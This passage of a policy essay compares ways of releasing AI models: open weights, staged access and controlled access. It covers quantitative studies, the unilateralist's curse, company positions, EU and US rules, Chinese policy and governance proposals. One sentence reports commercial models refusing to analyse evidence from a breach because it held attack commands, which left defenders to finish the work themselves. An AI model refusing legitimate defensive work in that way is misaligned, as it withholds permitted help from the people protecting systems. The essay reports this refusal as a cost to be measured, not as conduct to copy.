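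The rival's open model changes this result too. All four options then add five attacks or fewer, so they all pass, and publishing is again the best option. A limit on what the model can do would not depend on the rival's release. Under the rule in *Superintelligence Strategy* against publishing models that can create weapons of mass destruction, a developer would have to withhold such a model even if someone else had already published one.

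### Published comparisons

Most published comparisons of release options, such as the one by Seger and colleagues, don't score the options. Solaiman and colleagues leave the weighing to developers and policymakers. Two quantitative models from July 2026 are closer to the example, although neither scores safety, accessibility, transparency and innovation separately.

Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Each policy's score is the sum of its benefits minus the expected harm and a one-off penalty for irreversible losses. Under the baseline assumptions, early access for defenders scored slightly higher than open weights with safeguards. Commey then tested 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs, and repeated the test with narrower and wider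 ranges.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with default safeguards | 43.6% |
| Selected defenders first, then public release | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | 6.8% |

Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with the narrow ranges and 32.3% with the wide ones. These shares depend on which inputs Commey considered plausible, so they are not probabilities. The size of the benefits affected the ranking at least as much as how quickly attackers found substitutes, so policymakers who compare the options only on security can easily choose the wrong one.

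Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, reach a more confident answer. They model a race in which a defender must find a flaw, then write, test and distribute a fix, while an attacker need only find the flaw and build an exploit. The developer can release a new model to both sides, to the defender first, or to neither. Giving both sides a better model increased attacks and barely helped the defender. Giving it to the defender first was the best choice in 80% to 95% of trials, depending on which pair of successive models they simulated. For Claude Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks with two flaws to fix and about 12 weeks with one.

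That consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because the trials varied only the models' abilities, which came from a panel of five AI personas, all running on GPT-5.1. Landolt and colleagues had no measurement of how much a developer loses by delaying, so they picked a value from the range in which the choice was not obvious in advance. They also assume that the attacker can use only the previous generation of models until the developer releases the new one, with no leaks and no rival releases. Commey lets attackers find substitutes and gets a much more divided result.

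Neither study settles what a real developer should do. Commey names six quantities that nobody has measured, including how often hosted models block legitimate defensive work. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, commercial models refused to analyse the evidence because it contained real attack commands. The company's staff completed the analysis with their own copy of GLM-5.2. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to check whether an API's safety score accounts for the defensive work it blocks.

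### Checking someone else's comparison

The Government Analysis Function recommends using a reviewer from outside the programme that needs the decision. That reviewer could start with six checks for a release.

| Check | Question to ask | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Could the developer really run each option, and is a realistic one missing? | Only "open" and "closed" appear |
| Baseline | Which existing models does the comparison assume, on what date and for which attackers? | One figure covers both states and petty criminals |
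| Ranges | Did the panel know the best and worst results on each criterion when it set the weights? | The list of options changed and the weights did not |
| Double counting | Does the same benefit appear under two criteria? | A criterion rewards a control, such as identity checks, as well as the harm it prevents |
| Sensitivity | How far would each weight or estimate have to move to change the winner? | The comparison gives one set of weights and no ranges |
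| Dissent | Who disagreed, was it about facts or values, and what would win on their figures? | The record contains only the agreed numbers |

Scoring controls as well as results is particularly unfair to open-weight release. A developer can't check the identity of everyone who downloads the weights, so open release loses points for identity checks even when the model is too weak for them to matter.

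If a panel member can't say how many users would make up for an extra attack because "it depends" on the safeguards, the Government Analysis Function would treat this as a sign that the criteria interact. A reviewer should also find out who supplied the numbers, since in the Function's guide, specialists estimate how options perform and a separate group states preferences.

The comparison should specify which developments would justify revisiting it. Commey's suggested triggers are a new foreign open-weight model, a large fall in running costs, evidence that people are removing the safeguards, and a failure to deliver promised protections.

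Finally, the reviewer should redo the arithmetic. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* gives an example in which raising the largest weight from 50% to 60%, and adjusting the others, moves Option C from second place to first. But Option C's score on one criterion is 40 at first and 80 in the later calculations, with no explanation. With the original 40, Option C would not have ranked first under either set of weights.

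## Who decides, and under what rules

A comparison that passes all these checks can still lead to a bad outcome, because other developers are making the same choice about similar models. Once one of them publishes its model, the others' caution achieves much less. Citing OpenAI's decision in 2025 to delay the open-weight model that became gpt-oss, Özcan and colleagues argued that careful assessments by individual companies can't make the whole field safe when many companies are reaching similar capabilities.

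### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five developers have similar models, and publishing any one model's weights would do more harm than good. Each developer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe to publish. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one publishes. With ten developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 65%.

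Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave this problem its name. If N people can each act alone, and each has a probability p of wrongly thinking that the action is good, the chance that someone acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. The group's average estimate may be accurate, but its most optimistic member decides. In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner who reportedly thought that a few "could do little harm", imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

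Requiring everyone to agree risks the opposite error, which is withholding a model that would do more good than harm. If five regulators must each approve such a model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 41% chance that the public never gets it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. A developer far ahead of its rivals can also keep a benefit from the public, because nobody else can supply what it wrongly withholds.

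| Who decides | Chance of releasing a harmful model | Chance of withholding a beneficial one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| One body decides for everyone | 10% | 10% |
| Three of five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Majority voting looks best here only because the five make independent mistakes. If they all rely on the same flawed test, they will be wrong together, and every figure in the table becomes 10%.

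A developer can also correct for the curse without a vote. Its decision to publish matters most when every other developer has decided against publishing, so Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it ask what it would believe if they all had. Suppose half of the models under consideration are harmful and each developer judges correctly nine times out of ten. A developer that judges its model safe has a 90% chance of being right. If four others had independently judged an equivalent model harmful, that chance would fall to about 1 in 730.

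This reasoning works only if the other developers would have published a model they considered safe. A company that sells access to its models has a commercial reason to keep the weights private, so keeping them private is only weak evidence that the model is dangerous. A developer would learn more by asking its rivals for their test results.

Some critics think the curse is overrated. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points to people who did good by defying the majority, such as Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman. It also quotes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that a rule of conforming might not have had good results in the past. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often catch the mistakes it describes. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug can pass it on despite doubts about side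 effects, because later trials will look for them.

Armstrong thinks the curse is most serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and in 2016 cited future AI as an example of all three. Published weights fit this description well because no later trial can stop a bad release. The curse is a strong reason to withhold the first open model with a dangerous new ability, but a weak reason to withhold a small model that adds little risk.

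### What the main companies want

Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good. AI companies also have commercial interests, which became apparent in July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and some American officials considered restricting Chinese models.

Microsoft's open letter of 24 July had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Nvidia and Meta. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want governments to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, fund shared datasets, and help start-ups and researchers get computing power. Nvidia and many of the other signatories would profit from wider use of open models.

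Google and OpenAI, which both sell mostly closed models, signed the letter over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as an opponent. Signing did not commit either company to publishing its best model.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply published by the company that it had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression, which it could do without publishing any weights. His second worry is that people will misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Forbidding American businesses to use Chinese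 models would not prevent this, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei also rejects the letter's suggestion that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences could take years to develop. He therefore wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also wants to restrict sales of advanced chips to China and act against large-scale distillation of American models.

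These policies would help Anthropic too, since two of them would hold back its cheapest competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect large companies from smaller rivals. The risk is smaller if the tests exempt less capable models, as Amodei suggests. But to be realistic, testers have to assume that attackers will remove an open model's safeguards, so even under a fair test, open models will fail more often than closed ones of similar ability, which would benefit Anthropic.

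Chinese developers have different reasons for publishing. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explains that open release helps start-ups attract investors and staff. These start-ups also have too few chips to serve many customers while training their next models, and publishing lets other companies run the current ones. Alibaba may also gain cloud customers. A commentary in Lawfare compares open release to China's earlier sales of cheap telecoms equipment abroad. The weights cost almost nothing, but countries that adopt them may buy the expensive hardware and services that go with them from Chinese companies.

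Other supporters of openness worry mainly about concentrated power. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, call Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and describe open models as the only counterweight. They object that Anthropic reduced its best model's abilities when customers used it to improve someone else's model. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* extends this concern to governments, because the American order that took Fable 5 offline in June showed that officials had a "kill switch". Open weights protect users from control by companies and governments, but they do less to keep the supply of new models independent, since someone still has to pay to train them.

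### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can produce text, speech, images or video. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk", meaning it could cause serious harm across the EU.

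| Duty | Most general-purpose models | Qualifying open-source models | Models with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and summarise the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
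| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let people use, change and share the model without payment. Kimi K3 might not qualify because its licence requires large hosting companies to make a separate agreement.

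The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks but can argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, is already above the threshold, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models could pass the threshold within months, and that experts and governments had urged the Commission to update it. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more open models, including some that add little risk beyond that of models already available.

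Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, model access and better safeguards from developers. It can also fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or make them restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers whose models were already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the AI Act.

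A recall order has little effect on weights that people have already downloaded. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, whose app Italy banned within 72 hours while the weights stayed on Hugging Face. The rules on modified models leave another gap, because someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the change requires more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and removing safeguards requires far less. The Commission therefore has the most influence before a developer publishes the weights.

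### American policy since 2024

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, studied whether to restrict open weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but that the government should develop the ability to monitor models and to act as they improved. Waiting to impose restrictions made sense only if someone monitored the models in the meantime.

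By June 2026, the president had signed an executive order to review AI models. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that such reviews should cover open-weight models, and that they will be unenforceable unless the government bans models that fail. Opponents reply that law-abiding American companies would obey a ban while criminals downloaded the weights abroad. This objection is strong when a model is already public but much weaker when the ban would stop an American developer from publishing a new one, although a foreign rival might publish something similar.

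Kimi K3 shifted attention to Chinese models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the administration was considering sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models through distillation. On 24 July, Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that some Chinese companies would almost certainly be added to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. Such sanctions can make it harder for a company to train its next model, but they leave its published models in circulation.

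Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that the US government compete by promising tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety. Hedlin thinks this would also make an agreement with China easier, because both countries would have to restrain models of their own. The plan relies on American researchers finding safeguards that attackers can't easily remove. Filtering the training data has only partly achieved this.

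### China's emphasis on openness and control

In a speech on 17 July, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for countries to "encourage open source and openness". Webster disagrees with some observers who took this as an endorsement of open weights whatever the risk, because Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI likewise emphasizes development and security equally.

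The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing their models, so Webster infers that it found the risks of models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change its mind, since it already monitors the platforms they would need to reach many people. A cyber threat to Chinese interests could change its mind. Uren reported in July that officials were considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models.

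TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, followed with a framework in September. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so open release of a very capable model remained possible in practice. But a foreign company that relies on Chinese models should plan for such releases to end.

### What export controls can reach

Export controls can't retrieve published weights, but Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A government can control access to a hosted model, as the United States did with Fable 5 in June, or limit the supply of computing power. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued new controls on advanced chips and on some foreign data centres that let customers use computing power remotely, according to *BIS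 Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Controls on computing power affect people who train large models far more than people who misuse existing ones. Restrictions on chips will rarely stop someone from renting enough computing power to repeat Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3. They could delay a more dangerous successor, which would take far more computing power to train, but they could also prevent a foreign hospital from running a large open model on its own machines.

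Chip controls may also encourage open release. If Chinese companies publish models partly because they can't serve all their customers, a worse chip shortage gives them more reason to publish. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls for abandoning export controls that fail and have serious side effects. That is too sweeping if it includes chip controls, which can reduce risk by delaying future models even though they do nothing about published ones.

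### Moving the decision elsewhere

*MAIAM* proposes that regulators decide who may use each model, based on three tiers. Anyone could download the models meant for learning, whose abilities would be deliberately limited. More capable models for research and business would require registration, and some would be available only through an interface. The most capable models would not have public weights, and only vetted organisations could use them. National AI safety institutes or similar bodies would run the system.

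They would rate each model on its capability, its autonomy, the fields it is meant for, and its purpose and safety record. The highest of the four ratings would determine the tier. This protects against a model that is dangerous in only one respect, but it also creates the opposite of the unilateralist's curse, because a single rating that is too high can put a model in too strict a tier. If each rating had an independent 10% chance of being too high, this could happen to up to 34% of models. Developers would need a quick way to appeal. *MAIAM* concedes that restricting the best models concentrates power, and that some developers will publish regardless.

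Mandatory outside testing would interfere less, because a developer could still choose how to release its model but would have to pass a test suited to that choice. In the United States, this requirement could conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should include the protections that apply to speech, which usually include a prompt decision and the right to go to court. These protections would also help when a regulator wrongly blocks a useful model.

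Developers could instead agree on shared thresholds, so that the most optimistic company no longer decides for everyone. The companies that made the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to set thresholds but did not commit to shared ones. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it also has an interest in preventing them. If a shared threshold is wrong, every developer makes the same mistake, so it needs regular review.

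CEPS would place duties on sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, because most downloads pass through them. A site could remove a dangerous model or delay its listing until someone had tested it. Determined attackers would find copies elsewhere, so these steps would mostly stop casual misuse.

| Proposal | Safety | Accessibility | Transparency | Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator-run tiers | Officials can cut off misuse of the best models | Anonymous and unvetted users lose access to them | Regulators see more; the public may not | Small companies may wait for approval or fail vetting |
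| Mandatory outside testing | Finds dangers the developer missed or ignored | Delays access, but permanently only for models that fail | Improves if testers publish their results | Costs small developers most, unless less capable models are exempt |
| Shared thresholds | One optimistic developer can't set the risk for everyone | One mistake can keep a useful model from everyone | Outsiders can check companies against one standard | Companies know the rules early but may agree on ones that suit them |
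| Duties for hosting sites | Slows casual misuse, not determined attackers | Harder to find models that sites reject | Researchers may lose easy access to models they want to study | Checking uploads may burden people who share altered models |

Outside testing is the best starting point because it corrects a developer's mistakes without anyone having to decide in advance who deserves access. The testers need to be independent of both the developers and governments that want to help their own companies.

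None of these proposals requires every developer to take part. Suppose four of the five developers in the first example let a panel decide for them, and the panel had a 1% chance of wrongly approving a harmful model. If the fifth still decided alone, with a 10% chance of error, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 41% to about 11%, and most of the remaining risk would come from the fifth developer.
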